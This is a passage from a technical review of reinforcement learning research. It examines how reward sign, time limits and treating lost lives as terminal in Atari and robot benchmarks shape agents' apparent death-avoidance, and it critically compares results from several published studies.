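In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found the effect of reward sign in working systems that used a form of imitation learning. In this method, a second network, the discriminator, tries to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward for fooling it. One common formula for that reward produces only positive numbers, and another produces only negative ones. With either formula, the algorithm implicitly gives zero reward after an episode ends, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode when rewards are positive and by cutting it short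 when they are negative.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the reward's sign alone by using an untrained discriminator that gave the same output for every action. They ran the test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls over. The agent had no information about the expert and received the same positive reward at every step. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. This is the clearest evidence that a positive reward and a terminal state are enough to produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation.

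The same bias did harm in a task that the agent was supposed to finish. With the positive formula, a simulated robot arm failed completely to learn from 600 human demonstrations of reaching for a block, because finishing would have ended its rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. The agent could then learn from the demonstrations whether an ending was desirable, instead of always treating the reward after it as zero.

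### Ends that are not real ends

Setting the value after an episode ends to zero is correct if the agent could have earned no more reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) examines a common case in which it could have earned more. Researchers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can practise from many starting positions. If the real task has no time limit, the agent could have kept collecting reward, and a target that treats the cutoff as terminal ignores that reward. Pardo and colleagues therefore treat an end as terminal only when the environment itself ends the task. At every other cutoff, they bootstrap from the estimated value of the last state.

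"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares treating a time limit as terminal with bootstrapping through it, using a small grid that has a goal worth 20 in one corner and a goal worth 50 in another. Each move costs 1, and episodes stop after three moves. An agent that treats the cutoff as terminal heads for whichever goal is nearer. An agent that bootstraps through the cutoff learns to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere, including squares too far away to reach it within one training episode. In Hopper, an agent trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

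When Pardo and colleagues made the time limit part of the task and showed the agent how much time was left, it learned to throw the robot forward just before the end. The dive gained some distance, and the agent was right to ignore the fall that followed, which came after the limit and couldn't reduce its reward. An Atari agent trained with life-loss termination ignores its next life in the same way, although the points from that life still count toward the game score.

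Pardo and colleagues apply their rule to any early end that doesn't come from the environment. Losing a life while others remain is such an end if the goal is to maximise the score of the whole game. If the goal were instead to score as much as possible with a single life, the terminal flag would be accurate.

The second part of the argument about time limits doesn't apply to lost lives. A time limit can interrupt play anywhere, so the agent is trained to expect future reward from some positions and none from similar ones, and these contradictory targets average out to a wrong value. Ending the episode at every lost life is at least consistent, because it treats every death the same way. Ending it only at game over can create contradictory targets if the agent can't read the life counter, because losing the last ball looks like losing any other, but only the last loss rules out further reward.

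Correcting the target also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. In the simulated races of Honda and colleagues, agents trained with collisions as terminal crashed in 70% to 87% of test runs, depending on the course. When the algorithm bootstrapped through the collision but treated the recovery as instantaneous, crashing carried almost no penalty apart from an explicit one for hitting a wall at speed, and the agents crashed in every run. The full method discounted for the actual recovery time and subtracted the average reward from every reward to keep the estimates stable. It reduced the crash rate to between 3% and 33%. Without subtracting the average reward, the agents crashed in 50%, 97% and 93% of runs on the three courses, which on two of them was worse than treating collisions as terminal.

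## Does ending episodes at lost lives improve scores?

In most direct tests, agents scored higher when their training treated a lost life as the end of an episode. DQN improved in Seaquest and, early in training, in Breakout. A much stronger agent showed larger gains in other games. The main exception is Montezuma's Revenge, where a DeepMind team reported far lower scores with life-loss termination, although their figures contradict one another. Few researchers have changed only the termination rule, and those who did used few runs and often few games.

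### DQN in Breakout and Seaquest

Roderick and colleagues trained their copy of DQN on Breakout and Seaquest under each termination rule. They trained for 50 million steps (200 million frames) and measured the average score every 250,000 steps. They don't state how many runs they made.

In Breakout, the agent trained with episodes that ended at each lost life improved much faster at first. The agent trained with episodes that ended only at game over reached similar scores about halfway through training, but with much higher variance. In Seaquest, the first agent scored significantly more throughout. Roderick and colleagues conclude that ending episodes at lost lives is essential for matching DeepMind's results.

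"Essential" seems too strong for Breakout. Like DeepMind, Roderick and colleagues kept the network that scored best in testing, so an agent that does well only some of the time can still produce a good final result. They also warn that DQN is unstable under any settings. In Breakout, its average score can be above 400 points and then fall to about 200 after another round of learning. With swings that large, one pair of runs could differ in variance by chance.

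Other details of the software also affect scores. When both agents were trained with life-loss termination, Roderick and colleagues' agent averaged 339 points in Breakout and DeepMind's averaged 401, but in Seaquest their agent scored about 1,000 points more than DeepMind's. They attribute these differences to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, and its learning rate. The gap between the two termination rules in Seaquest is harder to dismiss because it persisted through some 200 tests. Still, successive tests of one network are not independent, and a second training run might have given a different result.

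One would expect the fast start in Breakout, because the flag sets the future value after every death to zero from the first training batch. This advantage shrinks as the game-over agent's estimates improve.

It is more surprising that the game-over agent caught up at all. In the previous section's example game, an agent that reads the life counter loses almost nothing by its first death when γ is 0.99, so it should stay careless however long it trains. DQN may have avoided this because it can't easily read the counter, in which case every lost ball lowers its expected return by the same moderate amount. Carelessness also earns nothing in Breakout, since a player who doesn't return the ball soon stops scoring. In Seaquest, a submarine can keep shooting while its oxygen runs out, so an agent that gives little weight to early deaths would play differently from one that avoids them. That could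 explain why the gap lasted there. Roderick and colleagues instead point to Seaquest's greater complexity, with more moving objects and longer episodes. Two games are too few to decide between these explanations.

### Larger gains in later agents

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) tested both rules in *Dopamine*, using Google's research software of the same name. They compared DQN with two later agents based on it, C51 and a simplified version of Rainbow. C51 learns a probability distribution over returns instead of only their average. The simplified Rainbow adds rewards from several steps to each target and trains more often on steps where its estimates were badly wrong. They changed the termination rule with one line in a settings file and averaged the results over five runs.

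Castro and colleagues found that ending episodes at lost lives could make a "dramatic difference in reported performance", though less so for DQN. It raised scores in some of the simpler games.

They don't explain why the newer agents were more sensitive. One possible reason is that the flag's hidden penalty is larger for an agent that scores more. But the difference may also be one of scale. If DQN and Rainbow both gained 20% from the rule, Rainbow would gain more points because its score was higher to begin with.

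Castro and colleagues also show that training settings can change which algorithm looks best. In Seaquest, C51 beat the other agents by a large margin under the settings from the original papers, which included life-loss termination. Under *Dopamine*'s default settings, which use game-over termination, another descendant of DQN called IQN led from early on. The defaults also changed how often agents took random actions and introduced "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so the termination rule may have had little to do with the new ranking.

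The most detailed figures come from Clark and colleagues, who trained their agent, Beyond the Rainbow (BTR), for 200 million frames on each of five games, with and without a terminal flag at lost lives. Play continued after a lost life in both cases. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Game | Score without the flag | Score with the flag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 168,340 | 445,827 | 2.6 |
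| Double Dunk | 23 | 23 | 1.0 |
| Name This Game | 27,917 | 28,834 | 1.03 |
| Phoenix | 427,481 | 589,662 | 1.4 |
| Q\*bert | 42,927 | 130,348 | 3.0 |

Double Dunk is a basketball game without lives, so the flag shouldn't affect scores there, and it didn't. The gains in the other four games range from 3% to a tripling, and Clark and colleagues don't discuss why they vary so much.

The two columns may not be strictly comparable. The scores without the flag are the highest the agent reached at any point in training, but Clark and colleagues don't say whether the scores with the flag are also peaks. If the scores with the flag are final scores, the table understates the flag's benefit.

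Clark and colleagues also combine the five games into one score, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The combined score rose from 7.74 without the flag to 12.18 with it, an increase of 57%. It is an interquartile mean, which here drops the highest and lowest of the five results and averages the middle three. Battle Zone and Double Dunk are among the middle three both times, but the third game is Name This Game without the flag and Q\*bert with it. The increase therefore comes entirely from Battle Zone and Q\*bert. The large gain in Phoenix doesn't affect the combined score, because Phoenix had the highest result both times.

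BTR uses a discount factor of 0.997, so it gives more weight to distant rewards than DQN does. In the example game, losing the first of five lives under game-over termination reduces the discounted return by 1.90, compared with 0.08 at DQN's discount factor. Under life-loss termination, the reduction is 12.52. An agent like BTR has an incentive to protect its early lives even without the flag, but the flag still improved its scores considerably. This suggests that the rule does more than compensate for a low discount factor, perhaps by making the effect of dying on the return easier to learn.

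Differences of this size can distort comparisons between algorithms. Clark and colleagues compared BTR with PQN, a much faster algorithm whose published results used life information. PQN scored 3.86 on the combined scale after 400 million frames. BTR's score is 3.2 times as high if both agents train with life information, but only twice as high if BTR trains without it. Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers can't compare results obtained under different rules. Machado and colleagues call the usefulness of ending episodes at lost lives questionable, but acknowledge that agents often have difficulty learning the significance of losing a life when episodes end only at game over.

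The rule also makes episodes shorter, which can affect scores when an agent does something at the start of each one. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* studies ten networks that share a replay memory, with one chosen at random to play each episode. Ending episodes at lost lives shortens the turns, so no network goes as long without playing. For this reason, the paper includes tests with life-loss termination, with five runs per agent. Any change in such an ensemble's score could come from the shorter turns, the altered value of dying, or both.

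### The contradictory results from Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found that life-loss termination did harm. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. An agent that earns reward only from points rarely gets that far by chance. The DeepMind team therefore added an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent computes for itself when it sees an unfamiliar screen:

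$$\text{bonus} = \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}$$

Here $\hat N$ is an estimate of how often the agent has seen that screen before. A new screen earns 0.1, and one seen 100 times earns about 0.001. They added this bonus to A3C, an algorithm that runs 16 copies of the agent at once and directly learns the probability of taking each action, along with an estimate of value. They call the combination A3C+.

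A3C+ had the following average scores after 200 million frames, according to the text of the paper's appendix. In the stochastic version of the game, the emulator had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each frame.

| Version of the game | With life-loss termination | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 142.50 | 1127.05 |
| Deterministic | 273.70 | 273.70 |

In the stochastic version, the agent scored almost eight times as much without the rule. The highest score was 3,600 without it and apparently 500 with it. Bellemare and colleagues call the finding anecdotal and don't give the number of runs.

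Two separate training conditions are very unlikely to produce the same average to two decimal places, so one of the deterministic results is probably a copying error. The comparison above gives 142.50 as the score of A3C+ in the stochastic version with life-loss termination. The paper's main table of results gives the same score, but according to the accompanying text, those experiments did not use life-loss termination, so at least one of the two is wrong. If the main table and its text are correct, the comparison has no reliable score for the stochastic version with the rule, and the eightfold difference disappears. The sentence about the highest scores also mistakenly assigns both 3,600 and 500 to the same condition.

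Chance could also account for much of the difference. In the same paper, a version of DQN with an exploration bonus averaged 3,439 points in Montezuma's Revenge after 100 million frames, while one of its runs consistently reached 6,600. When runs differ this much, a comparison based on a few of them can easily favor the worse method.

The direction of the result is still plausible. Bellemare and colleagues argue that losing a life is very different from starting a new episode. Castro and colleagues add that an agent can't learn the true consequences of losing a life if the episode ends there. The effect should be strongest where progress requires repeated attempts at something dangerous.

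Suppose an agent with five lives faces a passage that it gets through one time in five. Each attempt takes 50 decisions, and after a death the agent starts again at the same spot. Let $V$ be the value of reaching the other side, and let γ be 0.99. Under life-loss termination, only the current attempt counts, so trying is worth

$$0.2\,\gamma^{50}\,V \approx 0.12\,V$$

Under game-over termination, the later attempts count as well:

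$$0.2\,\gamma^{50}\,V\,\big[\,1 + 0.8\gamma^{50} + \dots + (0.8\gamma^{50})^4\,\big] \approx 0.23\,V$$

If the agent could earn 0.15 $V$ by staying on the safe side and collecting small bonuses, the life-loss agent would stay, and the game-over agent would try the passage. The life-loss agent would then get little practice at the passage, so its chance of success would remain low.

This also explains why the termination rule could matter for A3C+ but not for ordinary A3C or DQN. Those two agents averaged less than one point in Montezuma's Revenge in every setting that Bellemare and colleagues report, so they expected almost no future reward for the terminal flag to remove. A3C+ also receives an exploration bonus, which is always positive and so gives every future life some value.

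### What the wider set of games adds

Bellemare and colleagues' main table covers 58 games in two settings, a deterministic one that ends episodes at lost lives and a stochastic one that doesn't. DQN scored higher in the deterministic setting in 33 games and lower in 25. In Breakout, it scored 259 points in the deterministic setting and 86 in the stochastic one, and in Seaquest it scored 3,035 and 1,181. In Space Invaders, it scored lower in the deterministic setting, with 1,101 points compared to 1,429.

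The results for Breakout and Seaquest agree with what Roderick and colleagues found, but they are weak support because the two settings differ in stochasticity as well as in the termination rule. Pong has no lives, so the termination rule can't affect it, yet DQN scored 19.2 there in the deterministic setting and 15.1 in the stochastic one. The contradiction over Montezuma's Revenge also casts some doubt on the labels for the whole table.

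If the labels are right, an effect on DQN may not carry over to other algorithms. DQN scored more than twice as high on Seaquest in the deterministic setting as in the stochastic one, while A3C scored practically the same in both, at 1,697 and 1,681.

The tests suggest that ending episodes at lost lives improves scores for DQN and its descendants in action games where points come often. Only the tests by Roderick, Castro and Clark and their colleagues isolate the rule's effect well enough to support this, and the size of the benefit varies widely between games. There is a good argument that the rule does harm in games where points are rare and progress is dangerous, but the only numbers supporting it are unreliable.

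None of these tests shows whether the flag helps because it marks deaths. Ending episodes more often also means the agent has to estimate rewards over a shorter future, which might make learning easier wherever the endings fall. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses a design that could separate these effects. Its agents play Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball with a paddle. In one condition, the game resets as usual but the agent receives no terminal signal. In others, the programmers insert false terminal signals every 7, 29 or 100 steps, regardless of what is happening in the game. The main comparison used 18 runs for each algorithm, far more than any of the Atari tests.

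An Atari experiment could likewise insert terminal flags as often as the agent loses lives, but at moments unrelated to those losses. In the example game, this would be equivalent to lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.985. If scores improved as much as they do with flags at lost lives, little of the benefit would come from marking the losses themselves.

### Why scores don't measure death aversion

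A higher score doesn't necessarily mean an agent is better at avoiding death. The score for a whole game is roughly the number of lives times the average number of decisions per life times the average points per decision. In the example game, that is 5 × 200 × 0.1, or 100 points. A more cautious agent whose lives last 300 decisions but who earns only 0.067 points per decision would get about the same score. A reckless agent whose lives last 100 decisions but who earns 0.25 points per decision would score 125. Roderick, Castro, Bellemare and Clark and their colleagues compare the termination rules by points and don't report how long each life lasted.

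Even in Breakout, where scoring depends on keeping the ball in play, score is only loosely related to survival time. An agent that digs a tunnel can break many bricks with a single return, so it can score more without surviving longer.

Time limits weaken the relation further. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that in easy games such as Atlantis, a trained agent never dies, so its score is nearly proportional to the playing time allowed. A 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Several leading agents have almost identical scores in such games because they all reach the limit. If agents trained under both termination rules reach it, any difference in their scores reflects how fast they collect points. Clark and colleagues stopped games after 108,000 frames (half an hour of play), so some of their agent's gains could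 in principle come from collecting points faster.

A recent experiment with a different kind of system shows that caution can change without a clear change in score. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images and written instructions, on Atari games. In Phoenix, where the player shoots at birds that drop bombs, the researchers added a few sentences to the instructions for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, warning the model that it would lose a life if a bomb hit it and telling it to make avoiding bombs its top priority.

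The model then focused more on survival, and its average score rose from 177.9 to 195.4. *AtariBench* takes this as a sign that survival can create more chances to score. But when the same model played 30 games of Phoenix to game over, its average score had a standard error of 19.5 points, more than the 17.5-point gain. The gain could therefore easily be due to chance.

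## Why do benchmark authors advise against it, and who still uses it?

Ending training episodes at lost lives often raises scores, but Machado and colleagues recommended that researchers end episodes only on the game-over signal. Their reasons concerned what an Atari score should measure. Later benchmark authors repeated the advice, but researchers have followed it inconsistently, and popular software libraries have different defaults.

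### Game-specific information and unfair comparisons

By 2017, hundreds of papers had tested agents on ALE. Training takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compared their results with those in earlier papers, even where the procedures differed. Machado and colleagues found that episode termination was one of these differences. In the first ALE benchmark, agents trained on episodes that lasted until game over. So did Blob-PROST, a linear agent from 2016 that performed about as well as DQN in several games. DQN's training episodes ended when the agent lost a life, and two of its best-known successors kept this rule. These were Double DQN, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values, and a version with prioritized replay, which trains more often on steps that the network predicted badly.

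Machado and colleagues object that the life counter is game-specific information, while ALE is meant to test whether one program can learn dozens of games without prior information about them. They also value the games because an independent party developed them, which keeps the experimenter's bias out of the tasks. A programmer who marks lost lives as endings brings some of that bias back by singling out one event as important. The rule also helps in some games and not others. It adds four endings to every game of Breakout and none to Pong, so an average over the whole set combines results learned with the extra help and results learned without it.

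They also call the rule's usefulness questionable, citing Bellemare and colleagues' result for Montezuma's Revenge. That objection has weakened, because the figures behind the result contradict one another and later tests found large gains in other games. The objection about game-specific information doesn't depend on scores. If anything, a larger gain strengthens it, because more of the agent's score then comes from the programmer's hint.

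Castro and colleagues call the rule a heuristic that adds artificial boundaries to the replay memory, and they repeat the point that it prevents an agent from learning the true consequences of losing a life. Those consequences differ from game to game. In Breakout, play continues with a new ball. *TopoExplore* (2026), which presents a method for exploring games with sparse rewards, describes death in Pitfall! as "a usable left-edge teleport", so an agent can die on purpose to get somewhere. If every death is terminal, the agent learns in both games that nothing follows a death.

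Another objection is that comparing agents trained with and without the loss-of-life signal is unfair, because the signal can help an agent learn to avoid death. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde make this argument in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* and propose a standard procedure, SABER, that forbids life information in both training and testing.

Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow under the conditions that Machado and colleagues recommend, with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no life signal. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%, the published Rainbow had a median score of 4.20% and the retrained version had 2.61%. This loss of 1.59 points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same conditions, so a difference in procedure can matter almost as much as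 a new generation of algorithm. But Toromanoff and colleagues changed all three settings at once and used their own implementation, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from removing the life signal.

The fairness argument is a reason for researchers to share a rule, but comparisons would be just as fair if they all ended training episodes at a lost life. Game over is the more convenient shared rule because it also applies to games without lives and matches how researchers count test scores.

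Clark and colleagues followed the advice for their main Atari results, but outside the benchmark they included lives in the reward when they trained their agent on the final level of Super Mario Galaxy, a Nintendo Wii game. The agent received a reward of 1 for gaining a life and -1 for losing one, on top of rewards for progress through the level. The episode ended when no lives remained. This doesn't conflict with the advice, because the aim there was to finish the level, not to compare learning algorithms.

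### The argument for marking lost lives

One defence of the rule is that researchers compare Atari agents with human players, who already know that losing a ball in Breakout is bad, while DQN starts without that knowledge. Machado and colleagues themselves accept that agents often struggle to learn this when episodes end only at game over. On this view, the rule gives the agent a small part of what human players know before they start.

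But people also know other things that help them play, such as that keys open doors and ladders are for climbing in Montezuma's Revenge, and the defence includes no reason to supply the fact about lives and withhold the rest. The flag also misstates what people know, because a person who drops the first ball in Breakout knows that this is bad but that four balls remain, whereas the flag marks the game as finished. A programmer who wanted to convey what people know could subtract a small fixed amount from the reward at each lost life, which would leave the later rewards in the learning target.

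The other defence is that the rule saves training time. Toromanoff and colleagues put the time to train one agent at about a week for one game on a single graphics processor, and more than a year for all 61 games. Clark and colleagues have since cut the time per game to under 12 hours on a high-end desktop, but a full set of games with several runs each still takes months on one machine. If the rule produces good play sooner, as it did in Roderick and colleagues' test on Breakout, it saves money.

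Saving training time is a good reason to use the rule if the goal is an agent that plays well. The rule is also harmless in an experiment on some other question, provided that every agent in the comparison trains under the same rule. But saving time doesn't justify the rule in a benchmark for general learning, because the same argument would justify giving the agent almost any accurate hint about a game.

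### Game over as a designer's signal

A defender of the rule can also reply, with good reason, that game over is itself a signal from the designers. ALE's programmers had to work out, game by game, how to read the score and the end of the game from the console's memory, and the life counter comes from the same memory. Castro and colleagues explain that an ALE episode ends when a human would normally stop playing, having completed the game or run out of lives.

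Even setting the value after game over to zero is a choice. The program restarts the emulator and the agent soon scores again, so a programmer could include the value of the next game's opening screen in the learning target. Researchers don't do this because they report scores per game.

Benchmark authors also end episodes for reasons unrelated to the game. Machado and colleagues stopped play after five minutes, and most later researchers stopped it after 30. Toromanoff and colleagues would prefer no limit, since the human records took hours of play, but found they needed one. In Battle Zone, a bug sometimes leaves the emulator in a state where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earn a reward nor end the game. SABER therefore stops an episode after five minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours in total.

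The reply is right that every Atari agent's training depends on its designers' decisions about endings, but that doesn't make losing a life equivalent to game over. For the score that researchers report, a future value of zero is correct after game over but wrong while the agent still has lives.

The reply is stronger in the debate about self-preservation than in the debate about benchmarks. When an agent trains until game over, its designers still assign a zero to its last death in each game. In Breakout, switching off life-loss termination reduces the number of deaths marked as terminal from five per game to one.

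Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, uses ALE as an example to argue more generally that researchers should be more precise about how a benchmark corresponds to the mathematics it represents. This precision matters for lost lives because two researchers can both report training DQN on Breakout, with the same screens, actions and rewards, yet have trained it on different Markov decision processes if only one of them treated a lost life as terminal.

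### Which agents used which rule

The best-known agents of 2015 to 2018 trained with life-loss termination. Castro and colleagues list it among the published settings of DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN. Their own software, Dopamine, turns it off by default, as Machado and colleagues advise. Castro and colleagues also released trained versions of all four agents, from five runs on each of 60 games, so other researchers could compare their work with agents whose training episodes ended only at game over, without retraining those agents.

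Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) trained an agent based on R2D2, a 2019 descendant of DQN with a recurrent network, and configured ALE to hide the life-loss signal. Their paper, *When Should Agents Explore?*, describes the exploration mechanism as the only major change to conventional R2D2. This suggests that the original agent ignored lost lives too, although they may not have counted this setting as a major change.

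Recent practice is mixed. Clark and colleagues cite Schmidt and Schmied (2021), whose work they built on, as an example of researchers who pass life information to the agent. *TopoExplore* ends episodes at lost lives in Montezuma's Revenge but not in Pitfall!, where dying is a useful way to travel. It uses the same settings for Go-Explore, the older method it is compared with, so the comparison is fair. But choosing the rule separately for each game uses even more game-specific knowledge than applying it everywhere.

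The rule is hard to find in some papers. Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, shrink the replay memory by storing jumps of ten steps in place of most single steps. Their table of Atari settings lists the time limit, image size and use of greyscale, but no termination rule. They take their other settings from Dopamine, so their episodes probably end at game over. The choice matters for their method because a jump stops early at a terminal state, so with life-loss termination every death would cut a jump short.

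Many users never change a library's default settings, and the defaults for lost lives differ. The Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 has an option, `terminal_on_life_loss`, that ends episodes at lost lives and is on by default. Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, has an option with the same name, but it is off by default. So is the equivalent option in EnvPool, a library that runs many games in parallel. A researcher who moves an algorithm from one library to another can therefore change the rule without noticing.

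| Agent or software | Year | Terminal state in training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the first ALE benchmark | 2013 | Game over | Machado and colleagues |
| DQN | 2015 | Lost life | Castro and colleagues |
| Double DQN, DQN with prioritized replay | 2016 | Lost life | Machado and colleagues |
| Blob-PROST | 2016 | Game over | Machado and colleagues |
| C51, Rainbow, IQN (as published) | 2017–2018 | Lost life | Castro and colleagues |
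| DQN, C51, Rainbow, IQN (Dopamine defaults) | 2018 | Game over | Castro and colleagues |
| Rainbow (SABER) | 2019 | Game over | *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* |
| Agent based on R2D2 | 2021 | Game over | Pîslar and colleagues |
| Schmidt and Schmied's agent | 2021 | Lost life (flag only, the episode doesn't reset) | Clark and colleagues |
| Beyond the Rainbow (main results) | 2025 | Game over | Clark and colleagues |
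| TopoExplore and Go-Explore | 2026 | Lost life in Montezuma's Revenge, not in Pitfall! | *TopoExplore* |
| Endpoint Replay | 2026 | Not in the settings table, probably game over | Panahi and colleagues |
| Stable-Baselines3 | Default | Lost life | The library's Atari wrapper |
| Gymnasium, EnvPool | Default | Game over | The libraries' Atari options |

Anyone who cites "Atari agents" as evidence that learning systems come to avoid death has to check which rule each agent was trained under. The rule is usually in the paper's list of training settings or in the configuration file of the released code. If neither mentions lives, the next place to look is the default in the version of the library that the researchers used. The algorithm's name isn't enough to identify the rule, since Rainbow appears in the table under both. Neither is the date, because some agents trained until game over before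 DQN existed and others still trained with life-loss termination in 2026. A statement that the agent played whole games may describe only the tests, as it does for DQN.

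## How do agents treat dying when a lost life does not end the episode?

Without life-loss termination, what an agent learns about dying depends mostly on what the game does after a death. The agent tends to avoid dying if death sends it somewhere it earns less, but it may die on purpose to reach somewhere it earns more. Researchers have observed both behaviors, mostly while studying something else, such as exploration or human oversight. Much of the evidence therefore consists of remarks, scores and charts, and few researchers measured how often their agents died.

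### Curious agents with no score and no end signal

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games without using the game score at all. The agents earned only an intrinsic reward. A neural network predicts what will follow from the current screens and the agent's action, and the reward is the size of its error:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

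Here $x_t$ is the last four screens, $a_t$ is the action and $f$ is the prediction. A second network, $\phi$, turns the next screens into a shorter list of numbers, because predicting every pixel worked badly. The error is large for situations the agent has rarely seen and shrinks as the predictor trains on them. An agent that maximises this reward therefore has to keep finding new situations.

Burda and colleagues also removed the end signal, even at game over. When a game ended, the emulator restarted and the learning target still included the estimated value of what came next, so no state was terminal. They write that dying is a step like any other for such an agent, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

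"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" reports that its agents avoided dying even though a lost life did not end the episode. The paper's explanation is that dying returns the agent to the beginning of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so it earns little intrinsic reward there. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the remaining wall more irregular and less familiar, which earns the agent intrinsic reward, and it collects points as a by-product. When it runs out of lives, the wall returns to its full, uniform state and the agent earns little intrinsic reward from it.

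The reset can cost a lot. Suppose a curious agent earns 0.1 per decision while the wall is half broken, but only 0.02 per decision for the first 100 decisions after a restart. With γ at 0.99, the restart costs it

$$0.08 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 5.07$$

Uninterrupted play would be worth 10, so the restart removes about half of the agent's expected return, while a terminal flag would remove all of it.

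But the loss of 5.07 applies only to game over, and most lost balls in Breakout don't end the game. Burda and colleagues use "death" for the event that resets the wall. After any of the first four balls, the broken bricks stay broken and the agent can continue with the same unfamiliar pattern. If the agent can't read the life counter, one lost ball in five brings the reset, so the average loss is about 1.01 per ball. If it can read the counter, and loses a ball every 200 decisions as in the earlier example, the loss is about 0.04 for the first ball and about 3.4 for the last. Every lost ball also has a smaller deterrent, because the screen stays still until the agent presses fire, which makes it very easy to predict.

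These agents received no score, and no flag marked a lost life or game over. Dying affected them only by putting the player back at the start, where the reward is lower than elsewhere. The sign of the reward no longer matters, because no state has a fixed value of zero.

Burda and colleagues' finding is the best evidence that agents can learn to avoid dying without any terminal state, but it is fairly thin. They report the avoidance as something they observed in practice and give no count of deaths. In Breakout, an agent rewarded only for seeing new brick patterns would have to return the ball anyway, so its returns don't show whether the reset affected its behavior.

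The paper charts average episode length in eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., but episode length is a poor substitute for a count of deaths, as Pong shows. Pong has no lives, yet the curious agent's episodes grew longer while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximising the number of times the ball bounced. When they let curious agents control both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the emulator failed. If the same growth in episode length had appeared only in Breakout, where the agent can lose lives, it would have looked like the agent was avoiding death.

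Curiosity also did not produce competent play in every game. Curious agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the games, depending on how $\phi$ was built. In some they did worse than random, and Burda and colleagues name Atlantis as an example of poor results. Since well-trained agents never die in Atlantis, a curious agent that scores badly there has probably not learned to survive.

### The end signal as a hint about the score

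Burda and colleagues removed the end signal because they thought it "can often leak information about the true reward function". Their example is an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 when it dies. They state, without giving scores, that this is enough for a high score in Breakout, because the agent has to keep returning the ball to make the episode last. The reward does not depend on bricks or points, so the useful information comes from the end signal, which marks the event a good player has to prevent.

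The same thing would happen with any reward that is always positive, including curiosity. If a curious agent learned Breakout with the end signal switched on, nobody could tell whether it had learned from curiosity or from the signal. Burda and colleagues say that earlier experiments on learning without a game score neglected this. Kostrikov and colleagues measured the effect in a one-legged robot, which learned to stay upright from a constant positive reward and a terminal state.

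An end-of-episode signal is a strong hint about how to score only in games where the score rises with survival. In Breakout, staying alive and scoring are nearly the same task. In Pong, an agent rewarded 1 per step would do best to keep a rally going forever, which wins nothing. In games like Breakout, it is especially hard to credit an agent's avoidance of death to its own learning.

This argument also applies when only game over ends the episode, because that signal still marks running out of lives as the event to prevent. To test whether agents avoid dying without any such hint, an experimenter has to remove both the life-loss and game-over signals, as Burda and colleagues did. They switched the end signal back on in a side experiment that added the game score to the intrinsic reward in games with sparse rewards.

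### Game over and caution in Montezuma's Revenge

The clearest comparison of agents with and without a terminal state comes from a second paper on exploration, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which used a different intrinsic reward. One neural network has random weights that never change, and a second is trained to reproduce its output for every screen the agent sees. The agent's bonus is the second network's error, which is high for unfamiliar screens because the network has had little training on them. Unlike predicting the next screen, this task always has a definite answer, so the agent can't earn endless reward by watching something random.

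They argue that such an agent should not treat game over as terminal, using the example of an invented player called Alice. She wants to try a tricky manoeuvre that may lead to a secret room but will probably end her game. If game over ended the episode in her learning, her future return after it would be exactly zero, which "might make her overly risk averse". Her real loss is the time it takes to replay the opening, which bores her because she already knows it.

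In an invented example, the secret room is worth 10 to Alice, she reaches it three times in ten, staying where she is safe is worth 4, and starting again is worth 3. If game over is worth zero, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she stays put. If game over leads to a new start, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, so she tries it, even though her chance of dying is the same.

Burda and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge with agents rewarded only by the exploration bonus. Some agents treated game over as terminal and others did not. The paper lists "terminal on loss of life" as off for all experiments, so a lost life was never terminal. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of setting future value to zero at game over, which researchers still do when they follow the advice of benchmark authors.

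The agents without a terminal state explored more than those that treated game over as terminal, both in rooms found and in points they happened to collect. Among the agents without a terminal state, those with a discount factor of 0.999 found more rooms than those with 0.99, and one of them reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Four of the five runs with 0.999 had a best score of 6,700. The paper charts the results for the agents that treated game over as terminal but doesn't give their room counts in the text.

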